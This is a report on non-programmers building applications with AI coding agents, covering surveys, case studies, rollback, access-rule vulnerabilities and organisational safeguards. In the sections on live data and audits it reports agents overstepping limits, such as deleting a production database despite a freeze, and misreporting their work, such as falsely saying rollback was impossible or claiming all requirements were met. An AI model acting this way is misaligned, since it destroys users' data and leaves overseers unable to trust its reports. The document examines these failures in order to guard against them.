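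Fawzy and colleagues then used a regression, a statistical method that separates the influence of several factors, to find out what explained these differences. The factors were people's group, how long they had vibe coded, and how many hours a week they spent vibe coding and programming without it. Group no longer predicted any difference once the other factors were included. People reprompted less if they had vibe coded for longer or programmed more without it. Each step up the survey's scale for either factor was associated with about 15% lower odds of a higher reprompting score. People who programmed more without vibe coding also checked more often, but weekly hours of vibe coding had no significant association with reprompting or checking.

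This is not very encouraging for a business analyst. More time with the tools may reduce reprompting, but only programming without them was associated with more checking, and 46% of the non-developers never did that. The survey was taken at one point in time, so it cannot show that practice changes people's habits. Perhaps people who dislike reprompting are more likely to learn to program.

The groups differed most in giving up, but nothing in the regression significantly predicted it. Fawzy and colleagues conclude that practice and exposure to the tools drive the differences between the groups, but their figures do not support this for giving up.

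These findings are all self-reported. Professionals may exaggerate how carefully they check, and non-developers may be more willing to admit that they are lost. Fawzy and colleagues therefore treat the gap between awareness and action as a hypothesis to test by observing people at work. Many of the non-developers were also not building for a company, as 65% vibe coded as a hobby and 28% did so for work.

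### Asking why the program did something

Some respondents to the survey said that seeing how generated code runs would make it easier to trust. The Whyline offered something close to this. Ko and Myers built it for Alice, a system in which beginners program animated 3D scenes. If a character failed to move, the user pressed a "Why" button and picked a question about the missing movement from a menu. The Whyline used its recording of the program's run to trace the problem back to the step or condition responsible, and showed the user that chain of events.

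In the example expense application, the author would ask, "Why didn't this €1,200 claim go to finance?" A Whyline-style answer would be that the approval step ran at 14:02, set the status to Approved, and never compared the total with a limit. After reading that, the author would have no reason to ask for a change to finance's screen.

Today's authors can type the same question into a chat in their own words, but it is unclear whether any current no-code builder reliably answers from a record of the actual run. An agent can run a program and read its logs, which would give it similar evidence, but it can also infer an answer from the code alone. An inferred answer may look the same in the chat and may be wrong about this particular claim.

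The author can partly check the agent's explanation by asking for a history page that lists every change to a claim, with the time, the person, the old status and the new one. The agent writes that page too, so the author should check it against a few test claims before comparing it with the explanation. In the example, the history would show the €1,200 claim going straight from Submitted to Approved, which would rule out finance's screen as the cause.

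### Which people succeed

Two studies of students give some idea of who can build a working application by prompting. In *Feasibility of AI-Assisted Programming for End-User Development*, Weber (2025) asked industrial engineering students to use a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to make a survey form that ran in a browser and saved the responses in a Google Sheet. The students first saw a finished example and a 20-minute introduction.

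Of the 33 students who answered the follow-up survey, 24 reported having a working form. Most of those 24 had spent at least two to three hours on it. The most common difficulty was connecting the form to the spreadsheet, which 15 students mentioned, while only four mentioned faulty code. A builder with its own database would remove much of that difficulty. Weber suggests that companies provide a platform with such connections. The students most often asked for training.

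Most of the students Weber calls non-programmers had at least some coding experience from introductory classes. The students also judged their own success. A form can show a thank-you message without saving the response, so a student who never opened the spreadsheet could have reported success by mistake.

Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) measured success more strictly in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*. They had 100 students in Zurich complete three tasks, including recreating a small application and adding a feature to one. The students could try the application and send more prompts, but could not see the code. A grader then scored each feature without knowing whose work it was. The students also took tests of computer science, writing and general reasoning.

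Students with better computer science scores tended to build better applications (a correlation of 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), as did better writers (0.29). Together, the two skills explained about 21% of the differences in performance, with computer science contributing roughly twice as much as writing. After the researchers accounted for general reasoning, the link with computer science remained, but the link with writing was no longer statistically significant.

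The code was hidden, so the students who knew more computer science could not have benefited from reading it. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer science may teach people to break a problem into parts and specify behaviour precisely. If so, an author could learn some of these skills without learning to write code. Prompt quality, which another expert graded separately, was more strongly linked to success (0.48) than either test score was.

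The students who used language models most often did somewhat worse, which surprised the researchers. This finding came from an exploratory analysis and may not hold up, but it suggests that chatting with a language model every day does not replace learning to describe an application well.

Everyone in the study had taken an introductory computing course, so it does not show how a complete beginner would do. It also does not prove that teaching analysts computer science would make them better at this.

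### A teacher's application for school trips

The most detailed favourable case comes from Cristina Mancas, a primary school teacher in Bucharest with no background in software development. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes how she used Google's tool to build an application for managing school trips, working entirely in Romanian. Her co-author, Christian Mancas, is a database expert.

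The teacher did not begin with four sentences. The written specification fills more than a page, and much of it consists of rules with examples:

- A school's name is unique within its town.
- A class has between 10 and 27 students.
- A student belongs to at most one class in a calendar year.
- Only students from the class that organises a trip can register for it.

It also lists the forms, menus, queries and reports, down to the order in which a drop-down list should show a destination, its town and its county. The teacher was already skilled at using applications made with Microsoft Access, an older database program, and so knew roughly what to ask for. The database expert added four technical requirements, such as requiring every link between tables to point to an existing record.

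Google AI Studio built the application in about seven minutes. The application had sensible tables and realistic sample data, and it followed most of the stated rules. When the teacher enrolled students in a class, the list showed only children who were old enough and not yet enrolled that year. The application would not save two students with the same name and date of birth.

The two authors then tested it for more than 24 working hours. The teacher tested how the application behaved, while the expert examined the tables, the queries and the backup file. They found plenty of faults:

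| What they found | Did the specification cover it? |
|---|---|
| The calendar blocked birth dates before 2013, but the form accepted any date typed by hand, even one in the future | Yes |
| A list of students who had not paid also included those who had | Yes |
| A table of trip totals had its headings shifted by one column | No, but plainly wrong |
| A student's age stayed the same after a change to the birth date | No, but plainly wrong |
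| The same class could have two identical trips on the same day | No, deliberately left out |
| A class from 2025 could go on a trip in the year 1 | No, the authors thought it obvious |

The specification gave the model rules to follow and gave the teacher a test oracle, because someone who has written "born after 2013" has an obvious test to try. But a tester who used only the calendar would have concluded that the rule worked. Mancas and Mancas list the enforcement of all requested rules among the application's strengths, although their own test with typed dates contradicts this.

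Google AI Studio's summary of the finished application did not help find these faults. According to the summary, the application met all the requirements and enforced the rule about birth dates. The summary also described the result as an Access application, although it was a web application with Access-style menus.

Mancas and Mancas set out to cover both testing and correction, but they have not yet reported a corrected version. For their next paper, they plan to send the whole list of faults to Google AI Studio and test the result. The case shows that a non-programmer can specify a useful database application and find many of its faults, but not that they can get those faults fixed without introducing new ones.

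It is also a single case with an unusually well-prepared author and an expert on hand. The expert built an Access version from the same specification in about four hours. The tested prototype took far longer in total, though two people writing a paper probably test more thoroughly than the job requires. An analyst without a database expert to consult would probably save less time than readers might infer from the seven minutes.

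### Going back to a version that worked

If a repair fails, the author can try to return to an earlier version. Undo reverses the latest change, while a version history keeps older copies of the application. Neither requires understanding the code, so they suit non-programmers better than most debugging methods.

The author has to know which version was right. A list of dates and times is little help, and an author who cannot read code cannot learn much from comparing the code of two versions. It is better to save a version before each request, name it for the change that follows ("before deputies"), and run the same short table of test claims on every version. If the €1,200 claim goes to finance in "before deputies" but not in the next version, the author knows that the deputies change caused the fault, without reading any code.

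Undoing a change is harder once people have entered data. Suppose employees submitted 60 claims in the illustrative expense application after the author published the deputy feature, and eight of them were above €1,000 and skipped finance approval. Restoring the old program brings back the second approval for new claims but leaves those eight approved. Restoring the old database as well removes all 60 claims. The author needs the old program, the current data and a list of the eight claims for finance to review.

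An undo button may not offer that combination. Replit's rollback, according to a description quoted by The Stack in July 2025, covers edits by the user and the AI, database changes, and the context of the conversation with the AI. This is convenient while all the claims are invented, but once there are real ones, the author has to find out exactly what the button restores before pressing it.

### Keeping the agent away from live data

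In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying out Replit's agent and posting about it on social media. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told it not to proceed without approval.

The agent then wrongly reported to Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data. In a post quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked. He told Fortune that, in hindsight, he should have challenged the agent's account of the damage.

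When Lemkin questioned the agent, it also generated an explanation of its behaviour, which included the claim that it had panicked. This explanation is a poor basis for preventing another deletion, because a language model can produce a plausible account of a mistake whether or not that account describes the cause. The statement from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, is more useful. He confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, and wrote that this should never be possible.

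Replit responded within days. According to Fortune, the company began separating development and production databases automatically, worked on better rollback, and started developing a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change the code. NDTV reports that Masad said users can restore backups with one click, offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation.

Separate databases are the most important of these measures. The freeze was evidently an instruction that the agent could violate. An agent without access to the production database cannot delete its records, even if it ignores its instructions. In the expense example, the agent would work on a copy of the application with invented employees and claims, while colleagues kept using the published version. Even if the hosting service keeps the two versions apart, as Microsoft's does, the author should check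 which database the working copy uses.

Separating test data from live data does not remove every risk, because a new version eventually has to run on the live data. If the author of the expense application splits the "amount" column into net and tax, the test copy may work with new sample claims, but publishing the change means converting every real claim that has only one figure, which programmers call a migration. A migration can damage live records even if nobody touched them during development, so the author should take a backup just before publishing and check several old claims right afterwards.

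Better models have not removed the risk. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Antipov (2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 confused a developer's live environment with the test environment and destroyed the database. Backups restored only part of the data. The developer presumably understood the two environments better than a finance analyst would.

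An author can prepare for this by restoring a backup into the test copy before the application goes live. If the claims, receipts and approvals all reappear, the backup works. If any are missing, or the author cannot work out how to restore the backup, the author should hand the problem to a professional before any colleague submits a real claim.

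## Security and data-access faults that the screens do not show

Once colleagues submit real claims, the application must also keep each claim from people who should not read it. In the illustrative expense application, the author's fourth requirement is that employees see only their own claims. Checking the screens is not enough to test this. The author signs in as one employee and sees that employee's three claims, then signs in as another and sees that employee's two. Both screens are correct, but either employee may still be able to read all 60 claims in the database.

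### The missing rule behind a correct screen

In many generated web applications, a program in the user's browser sends requests straight to a database on the internet. When an employee opens the list of claims in the expense example, the browser sends a request for "all claims from employee 17". The database returns three claims, and the screen shows them.

The restriction to employee 17 is part of the request, which the employee's own computer sends. Browsers have a developer panel that lists the requests a page sends. An employee can copy the request from there, delete the restriction and send it again. If the database has no access rule, it returns all 60 claims.

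Supabase, a database service that many generated applications use, calls its access rules row-level security, because the database checks them for each row of a table. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* shows the form of a rule that limits people to their own profiles. For the expense example, the rule could look like this:

```
ALTER TABLE claims ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY "own_claims" ON claims
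FOR SELECT USING (employee_id = auth.uid());
```

The first line turns on row-level security for the claims table. The rest lets a signed-in user read ("SELECT") a claim only if the employee recorded in it matches the user's ID, which the database gets from "auth.uid()". With this rule, an employee who deletes the restriction from the request still gets only three claims. The author's tests pass with or without the rule because the screens never send a request without the restriction.

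A later change can also remove the protection from an application that started out safe. On its own, the rule above blocks managers, who have to read other people's claims to approve them. Suppose the author sees an empty list on the manager's screen and tells the agent to fix it. The agent should add a rule that lets managers read their own staff's claims, but it may instead let every signed-in user read every claim. Either way, the manager's screen works, and each employee's screen still shows only that employee's claims.

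With row-level security on, the database also blocks any change to a record that no rule allows, so under the rule above employees could not edit even their own drafts. If the agent then adds a rule that lets employees change anything in their own claims, an employee could send a request that sets their €1,400 claim to Approved, even though no screen has a button for that.

### What an author can detect

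The easiest of these faults to detect is a setting that leaves the whole application open to the public. To check for it, the author opens the application's address in a private browser window, where nobody is signed in. If a sign-in page appears, the author should try to register with a personal email address, because some applications accept any address. The check takes a minute and requires no technical knowledge.

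A missing or wrong access rule is harder to find, because the sign-in page works and the fault appears only when someone sends a request directly to the database. The author can ask an agent or a colleague in IT to send such requests to a test copy, once for each kind of user. The author supplies the expected results. In the expense example, one employee should get three claims and the other should get two, their manager should get those five, and someone who has not signed in should get none. An agent can misreport a test, so the author should ask to see the returned claims instead of asking whether the test passed.

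If the address of a claim's page ends in a number, the application's author can sign in as an employee, change the number and see whether a colleague's claim opens. This check requires no help from anyone else. There is a fault if the claim opens, but there may be one even if it doesn't, because the database may still return the claim to a direct request.

Other weaknesses rarely show up in normal use. A common one is injection, in which a program treats text from a user as instructions. In the expense example, an employee could type code as the reason for a claim, and it would run in the manager's browser when the manager opened the claim. An author who tests the form with ordinary text such as "train to Lyon" will not notice the problem. Finding it takes a security scan or a specialist.

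### Applications that anyone could open

In May 2026, Red Access, an Israeli security company, reported 380,000 publicly accessible "assets" built with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. These companies host their customers' applications on their own domains, so the researchers used simple Google and Bing searches that combined those domains with other terms, according to WIRED's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data*.

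Published accounts differ on how many of the assets held sensitive company data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* puts the number at about 5,000. Red Access, in its own article for The Hacker News (2026), reports that about 5,000 assets "looked corporate" and that more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data. TechTarget's *Research shows the vibe coding security crisis CIOs can't ignore* gives the same breakdown, and WIRED reports close to 2,000 applications that seemed to reveal private data. The lower figure is therefore safer to use.

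Axios verified several of the exposed applications itself:

- A shipping company's application showed which vessels were due at which ports.
- A health company's internal application gave details of active clinical trials across the UK.
- A British cabinet supplier's application contained complete customer service conversations.
- Another application contained internal financial information from a Brazilian bank.

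Some applications that Axios viewed were no longer public a few days later, after the companies had heard about them. Red Access told WIRED that some applications would have let its researchers become administrators and remove the existing administrators.

Three of the four companies objected to how Red Access had disclosed the findings. Masad of Replit complained that Red Access gave his company only 24 hours before going to the press. Lovable said the report it received contained no addresses or technical details to act on. Base44 said Red Access had "deliberately withheld the URLs", though Red Access told WIRED that it had given Base44 examples. The fourth company, Netlify, did not reply.

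The companies also argued that public access can be a user's choice. Masad wrote that Replit lets users make an application public or private, so "public apps being accessible on the internet is expected behavior". Lovable said that the creator is ultimately responsible for an application's settings. Base44 said that the owners of two of the applications had chosen to make them public.

This is a fair point about an application meant for the public, such as a restaurant menu. But the researchers told Axios that some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed the setting, so an analyst who never saw that setting did not choose to make the application public. Neither article says which default each product used, so it is unclear how many owners made that choice.

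The findings establish that strangers could open real company applications. Axios's checks support this, and a few dozen apparent owners confirmed to Red Access that their data had been exposed. However, WIRED could not confirm that the data in the applications it reviewed was real, and Base44 argued that two of WIRED's examples looked like test sites or contained generated data.

The ratio of 2,000 to 380,000, about 0.5%, does not measure how likely an application is to leak, because the 380,000 assets include pages meant to be public and exclude every private application. The search covered only the companies' own domains, so it missed applications that customers host elsewhere. A search of this kind also could not find the fault in the expense example, where strangers cannot get past the sign-in page. Red Access sells protection against this risk, which is a reason to prefer the examples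 that journalists checked.

In November, the security company Claroc reported that anyone could open 35,578 applications made with another product, Grok's Build mode, without signing in. According to Popular AI's *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (2026), many were harmless, but one contained a hospital's staff roster and another a clinical briefing on a patient in intensive care.

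### Missing access rules in Lovable applications

The best-documented case of missing access rules dates from March 2025 and is listed as CVE-2025-48757 in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The primary account is *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025). Matt Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, and said so when he reported the problem to Lovable.

While looking at Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into websites, Palmer changed one of the page's database requests and received the whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses. He first suspected the access key in the page's code, which Supabase intends to be public. Supabase's *Aikido*, a page about a security scanner, explains that safety depends on correct row-level rules. Linkable had no such rule for its table of users.

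Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then wrote a script to test the 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. It opened each project's home page, recorded the requests the page sent, and repeated them, modified to request all the data. The script gained access to data at 303 addresses belonging to 170 projects (about 10.3%). The data included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for other services.

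The showcase was not a random sample of Lovable projects, so the 10.3% rate cannot be generalized to all of them. The script also checked only home pages, without signing in. It would have missed the fault in the expense example, where the application requests claims only after sign-in.

Replit competes with Lovable, which is a reason for caution, but the finding doesn't depend on Replit alone. Palmer reports that an engineer at Palantir, a data analysis company, independently found the same vulnerability in April and extracted people's debts and home addresses.

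Lovable responded by releasing a "security scan" with version 2.0 on 24 April 2025. According to Palmer, the scan checked only whether an access rule existed, not whether it was correct. In the expense example, a rule that lets every signed-in user read every claim would have passed.

A month later, Palmer tested Linkable again. The database now appeared to apply its rules to signed-in users, but when he removed the part of the request that identified the user, he could read everything. He could also add a record with its payment status set to "paid", although nobody had paid. A Lovable employee maintained the site, so even someone who presumably knew the product well had not fixed the fault.

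Palmer published the vulnerability on 29 May 2025, saying that Lovable had neither fixed the underlying problem nor told its users. His technical notice, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), describes access rules that "don't match the business logic". A check that only confirms that a rule exists cannot find these mismatches. Lovable disputes the vulnerability. According to the US government's record, NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the company's position is that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data.

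Professional developers made similar mistakes before the term "vibe coding" existed. Willison (2024), in *18th March 2024*, describes a scan in which security researchers found more than 124 million unprotected records across 900 applications that used Firebase, Google's platform for building applications that connect directly to a database. Only 24% of the owners they contacted fixed the problem. Non-programmers who have never heard of access rules are unlikely to respond better to such a warning.

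Two counts from autumn 2026 show that open databases are still common. UpGuard, a security company, checked about 300,000 websites that use Supabase by requesting a table called "users" from each. It found 16,326 databases with tables that anyone could read, 9,104 of them with personal data, according to *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a web page by Abbi Labs, which sells security scans. Antipov also reported more than 16,000 open databases and mentions messages and payment information among the exposed data. UpGuard's test could have missed databases without a "users" table, such as one with tables named "claims" and "employees". UpGuard also did not limit its count to generated applications.

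The other count covers Lovable alone. Crissy Field, a security company in Hamburg, searched a public web archive and found 159,041 Lovable projects dating from December 2025 to September 2026, of which 34,545 used Supabase. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports that 24,664 of those using Supabase (71%) sent database entries to visitors who had not signed in. Many of these applications were probably working as intended, since a shop, for example, has to send its product list to everyone. More worrying, the entries contained email addresses in 7,403 applications (21% of the projects with Supabase), although some of the addresses may have been public contact details. All these projects date from well after Lovable introduced its scan, but the figures do not show whether the scan helped, because the methods differ too much for a comparison with Palmer's 10.3%.

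### An audit of 200 applications

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, looked for security faults of every kind. They searched GitHub, a site where people store and share code, for traces that Lovable and Claude Code leave in a project. They kept projects that an agent had started and in which agents had written at least 90% of the code. This left 9,041 applications, of which 8,695 were web applications. Of the web applications, 984 were live on the internet, and they drew a random sample of 200 of these live applications.

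Two different agents, each with two sets of security instructions, audited every application and produced 11,150 reports. Removing duplicates left 2,125 possible vulnerabilities. Another agent tried to confirm each one, using harmless requests to the live application, and kept 1,287. Two of the researchers then checked these separately and kept the 1,186 that both judged an attacker could exploit.

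This is much stronger validation than a list of scanner warnings. Two outside experts also audited 20 applications, without seeing the results, to check whether the method had overlooked vulnerabilities. They found no new ones.

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91.0%) had at least one vulnerability, and half of those had six or more. The researchers rated 18% of the vulnerabilities as critical and another 47% as high. Broken access control, which includes missing access rules, was the largest category, with 339 vulnerabilities in 64% of the applications. Injection vulnerabilities appeared in 54% of the applications. Applications with up to 5,000 lines of code, which is probably the size of the expense example, averaged about two vulnerabilities each, but the sample included only 15 applications of that size.

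The 91.0% figure applies to public, open-source applications made with two tools. A company application that runs behind the employer's own sign-in could do better. The study also did not audit hand-written applications in the same way, so it does not show that agents write less secure software than programmers.

Deng and colleagues did not measure the skills of the people who built the applications, so their study does not show how non-programmers fare either. Claude Code began as a command-line tool for programmers, and people who publish code on GitHub often have some technical knowledge. But vulnerabilities were about equally common in the Lovable projects, whose creators probably included more non-programmers. The study is best read as evidence about code that agents wrote with very little human editing, which is also the kind a business analyst receives.

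The researchers examined how each vulnerability arose and sorted the causes into three classes. In a memory defect, the agent lost track of an earlier security requirement. In an objective defect, it put a working feature ahead of security. In a knowledge defect, the agent or the user did not recognise what security required.

| Class | Cause | Vulnerabilities | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|---|
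| Memory | A change reaches only part of the program | 110 | The agent protected a new part of an application but left 11 older functions open |
| Memory | Forgotten task | 50 | A note said to add password checking later, and nobody did |
| Objective | Design for a demonstration | 174 | The application stored secret access tokens in the browser in a form that anyone can decode |
| Objective | Side effect of a repair | 100 | To get around a sign-in error, the agent added a second way in with a fixed password |
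| Knowledge | Unstated security rule | 658 | A page displayed text from outside without making it harmless first |
| Knowledge | Step left to the user | 72 | A user published database backups because the agent had assumed that the user would exclude them |
| Knowledge | Invented technical detail | 13 | The code called an encryption function that does not exist |
| Knowledge | Insecure instruction | 9 | The project's instructions said to hide a secret key with a simple letter-shifting cipher |

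More than half of the vulnerabilities come from unstated security rules, such as the rule that the server has to enforce restrictions. The person who described the expense application wrote that employees see only their own claims but had no reason to add "and enforce this in the database". Side effects of repairs cause fewer vulnerabilities, but they matter to anyone who debugs by prompting. The careless repair of the manager's empty list is an example.

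### Better prompts, models and set-ups

Deng and colleagues then tested whether an agent would repeat the mistakes under different conditions. They chose 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each application to its state just before the fault appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature without mentioning security faults. The baseline set-up used the middle model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and a short prompt like one a non-expert might write. Each of the other seven set-ups changed one thing. They ran every set-up three times for each vulnerability, making 1,680 runs in total.

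| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the vulnerability returned |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| The prompt says the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| The agent receives a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| The prompt asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| The prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% |
| Detailed prompt with technical instructions | 45.7% |

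Asking for production-ready code, which anyone can do, cut the rate by more than half. It worked particularly well for unstated security rules, where the rate fell from 24.2% to 6.1%. Asking the agent to review its own changes made almost no difference.

The detailed technical prompt did worst. Deng and colleagues conclude from the records of the runs that the agent followed such instructions more literally and used less of its own judgement about security. They advise users not to supply technical details that they do not fully understand. This advice does not rule out detailed business rules, such as the page of requirements that the teacher in Bucharest wrote for the school-trip application. An author can specify who may read a claim without specifying how the program should check this.

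An agent had already introduced a vulnerability in each of the 70 tasks, and the researchers checked only whether that same vulnerability returned, so the percentages are not general failure rates. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but a newer model may not solve the problem without other changes. Within the GPT-5.6 family, the middle model did much better than the weakest, but the strongest did no better than the middle one.

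In 22% of the combinations of vulnerability and set-up, three identical attempts also gave different results. So two analysts could type the same prompt into the same builder, and only one might receive a safe application.

In 90 of the 434 runs in which the vulnerability returned, the agent recognised the risk but built the insecure version anyway, often adding a warning or a comment in the code. A programmer might read that comment but a business analyst will not, so Deng and colleagues recommend that an unresolved risk stop the agent from completing the task.

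### Safeguards that do not depend on the author

A platform can make new applications and tables private until somebody grants access. Supabase took a step in this direction on 30 October 2026. According to Abbi Labs, new tables are no longer reachable by default through the interface that browser programs use, but existing tables keep the access they had. Crissy Field's data ends in September, so it cannot show whether the change worked.

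A private default also makes some silent faults visible. If a database refuses every request that no rule allows, a forgotten rule produces an empty list, and the author will complain about it. If the database allows everything by default, the screen works despite the forgotten rule, so the author sees no fault. Even with a private default, the agent may respond to the complaint by giving everyone access to the claims table instead of only the users who need it.

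A platform could also refuse to publish an application until every table has an access rule, but Lovable's scan showed that requiring just any rule is not enough. It would be better to start with a standard rule that lets people read only the records they created. The platform could then ask a plain question about each exception, such as "Who else may read an employee's claims?" A finance analyst can answer that, but the agent still has to translate the answer into a correct rule, so the platform should test the result.

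Automatic scans differ in what they can find. Abbi Labs, for example, offers a free check that takes about 30 seconds and tests whether an application's public key can read its tables. That check sees what a stranger could see. For the illustrative expense application, three kinds of check would give these results:

| Who can read all the claims | Check that a rule exists | Check from outside, without signing in | Direct requests from two employee accounts |
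|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, because there is no rule | Finds the fault | Finds the fault | Finds the fault |
| Everyone, because the rule allows it | Misses it | Finds the fault | Finds the fault |
| Every signed-in employee | Misses it | Misses it | Finds the fault |

Only the direct requests from employee accounts reveal a rule that gives every signed-in employee access to all the claims. A platform could run that test automatically by creating two fictional employees with one claim each and checking whether either can fetch the other's claim. A safe default is that employees are not allowed to read each other's records, and the author can change this for an application such as a shared equipment list.

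Agents can also audit the code for injection and other weaknesses. In the study of 200 applications, the researchers removed duplicates from the agents' reports and confirmed only 56% of the possible vulnerabilities. The author of an application could not tell from that list which entries were real. After an additional agent tried each one on the live application, the researchers confirmed 92% of those that remained. The auditing took about 39 minutes of computing time per application, which seems reasonable for one that will hold employees' bank details or medical receipts.

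Giving agents a set of security instructions, as in the experiment, would leave less for such an audit to find, but the audit would still be needed. The instructions reduced the rate at which agents failed to apply a protection throughout the program from 13.3% to 3.3%, but the rate of forgotten tasks stayed at 28.6%. A platform could search the code for notes about unfinished work, such as a missing password check, and block publication until the agent has dealt with them.

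The low response to the Firebase warnings showed that finding a fault in a live application does not ensure that it gets fixed. The platform can close access itself, but this may break an application that colleagues rely on. Closing access would be easier to justify for a table of claims that strangers can read than for one that only employees can read, although the expense application's author would want both closed.

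## Organisational limits on building, sharing and publishing

Without waiting for a platform to shut down an unsafe application, an employer can decide in advance who may use a no-code builder, which company data a generated application may reach, who its author may share it with, and who must approve publication. These limits work even if the author cannot judge code. For instance, if the example expense application contains only invented claims and only its author can open it, a missing access rule does not expose any data.

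### What administrators could restrict in App Builder

App Builder, which was due to close at the end of November, gave administrators few controls. According to Microsoft, they could switch the agent off, assign it to particular employees or block people from using it. By default, employees could install it themselves.

Microsoft built other limits into App Builder. It supported only a SharePoint connector (a connector is a ready-made link to another system), and applications could not call outside services. This would have stopped the expense application from looking up an exchange rate, but also from sending a payment order to a bank.

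| Control | What it restricted | What it left unchecked in the expense example |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning or blocking users | Who could build | Whether those people built the approval rule correctly |
| One connector and no outside services | Where the application could get or send data | Which personal details the author collected |
| Sharing by link inside the company | Use by outsiders | Which colleagues with the link could see everyone's claims |
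| Audit logs and usage analytics | Nothing in advance | Whether a €1,200 claim skipped finance |

Microsoft's list did not include an approval step before sharing, and an author needed only to press "Share" to get a link. Administrators could see and manage the applications centrally, so a company could set up its own approval procedure.

Microsoft warned that deleting an application left its SharePoint site in place until somebody deleted the site separately. An analyst who tested the expense application with real claims and then deleted it could leave all the claims behind.

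### Data policies and sharing limits in Power Apps

Power Apps has finer controls. A data policy sorts connectors into three groups (business, non-business and blocked), and one application cannot combine business and non-business connectors. If the company classes Dataverse as business and a personal file-storage service as non-business, the expense application cannot copy claims from Dataverse to that service. The policy does not check which claims the application shows to which employee.

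In environments with Microsoft's additional management features, administrators can also cap how many people an author can share an application with, or forbid sharing with whole security groups. A cap of 20 people would keep a tool for one team from spreading through the company unnoticed, but the author could still share it with people who shouldn't have it.

A company can control publication by not letting authors create applications in the production environment. An administrator then has to move each application there, and the company can have it reviewed at that point. But the administrator may lack the same information about the expense policy that the agent lacked, so the company still has to decide who checks what.

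### Matching review to risk

A company that reviewed every generated application equally would spend much of its effort on low-risk ones, such as equipment lists. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026) advises organisations to increase review, testing and approval as the risk rises. Its scale runs from prototypes and internal tools that use no sensitive data to tools that check people's identity and handle secrets or personal information, or that support critical infrastructure.

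The expense application falls somewhere in between. It is internal, but a hotel bill shows where an employee slept and a pharmacy receipt may reveal an illness.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also warns about sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. If a user expects the code to be safe, the model may confirm this, and the user may then overlook a fault. The Centre recommends asking neutral questions and advises against treating the model's agreement as proof. In the expense example, the author could ask "What happens to a €1,200 claim after the manager approves it?" instead of "The second approval works now, doesn't it?", which shows the model which answer the author hopes for.

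Neutral wording removes only one source of error, because the agent may still misread its own code. An approver therefore learns almost nothing if a company's approval form asks whether the application is secure and the author pastes in the agent's assurance.

### Guidance from other governments

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026) have the strictest wording. They cover software written by people, by AI or by both. The rules include not using developers who lack the security skills their task requires, training such developers, and keeping a register of developers' skills. According to iTnews' *ASD draws a hard line on developers lacking security skills*, the guidelines are binding for government agencies and organisations that process government data, and voluntary for most others.

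The first rule, read literally, would exclude the finance analyst in the expense example. But the manual also counts AI as a software developer, so it is unclear whether an analyst who only describes the application is a developer or a developer's customer. The training rule is easier to apply. The Canadian Centre already offers a course for employees who build applications with little or no programming experience. Woznow writes in *Cyber Security Considerations for Citizen Developers* that security may not be "top of mind" for these employees.

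Britain's National Cyber Security Centre focuses more on the tools. In March 2026 it warned that AI-generated code poses "intolerable risks" for many organisations (ITPro, *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*). According to The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks*, the agency wants AI systems to produce secure code by default and organisations to make more use of automated review and testing. It also conceded that nobody yet knows exactly which safeguards will be needed.

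Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, wants to classify code by risk, as governments already classify data. Its chief technology officer, Chang Sau Sheong, says in GovInsider's *Governments spent years classifying data. Now they need to classify codes too* (2026) that the agency's review tools depend on this classification. One of these tools is an AI agent that flags bugs, security faults and breaches of the rules during development. In the expense application, such a scheme could class the code that decides who may read a claim as riskier than the code that sets a button's colour.

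Chang said that non-technical officers who build their own tools had "opened up a Pandora's box". GovTech nevertheless wants officers to vibe code prototypes, according to GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*. This is consistent with the Canadian advice, because a tool can do little harm while it is only a prototype.

### Three versions of the expense application

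Here is one way to apply risk-based review to the example expense application. The division of work is a proposal and does not come from any of the agencies.

| | Personal prototype | Team tool | Company payment system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Invented claims | Real claims from 12 colleagues | Real claims and bank details from all employees |
| Technical limits | No sharing and no company data | Named users only, no link to payments | The agent cannot reach production, and large payments stop for a manual check |
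| Business rules | The author tests them | A second person in finance tests them | The owner of the expense policy and an internal auditor test them |
| Access rules | No review | IT sends direct requests from test accounts | A security specialist reviews and attacks them |
| Code | No review | IT runs a scan and assesses the results | A professional developer reads it |
| Permission to publish | Not applicable | The team's manager, after IT agrees | The heads of finance and IT |

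The prototype can go without approval only if the platform enforces its limits, because its author will eventually want to enter a real claim to see how it looks. The Australian Signals Directorate's rule is to keep production data out of other environments unless they are at least as secure. A builder can detect when an author first shares an application or connects it to a company table, so it could require a review at either point instead of relying on the author to report that the prototype has become a tool.

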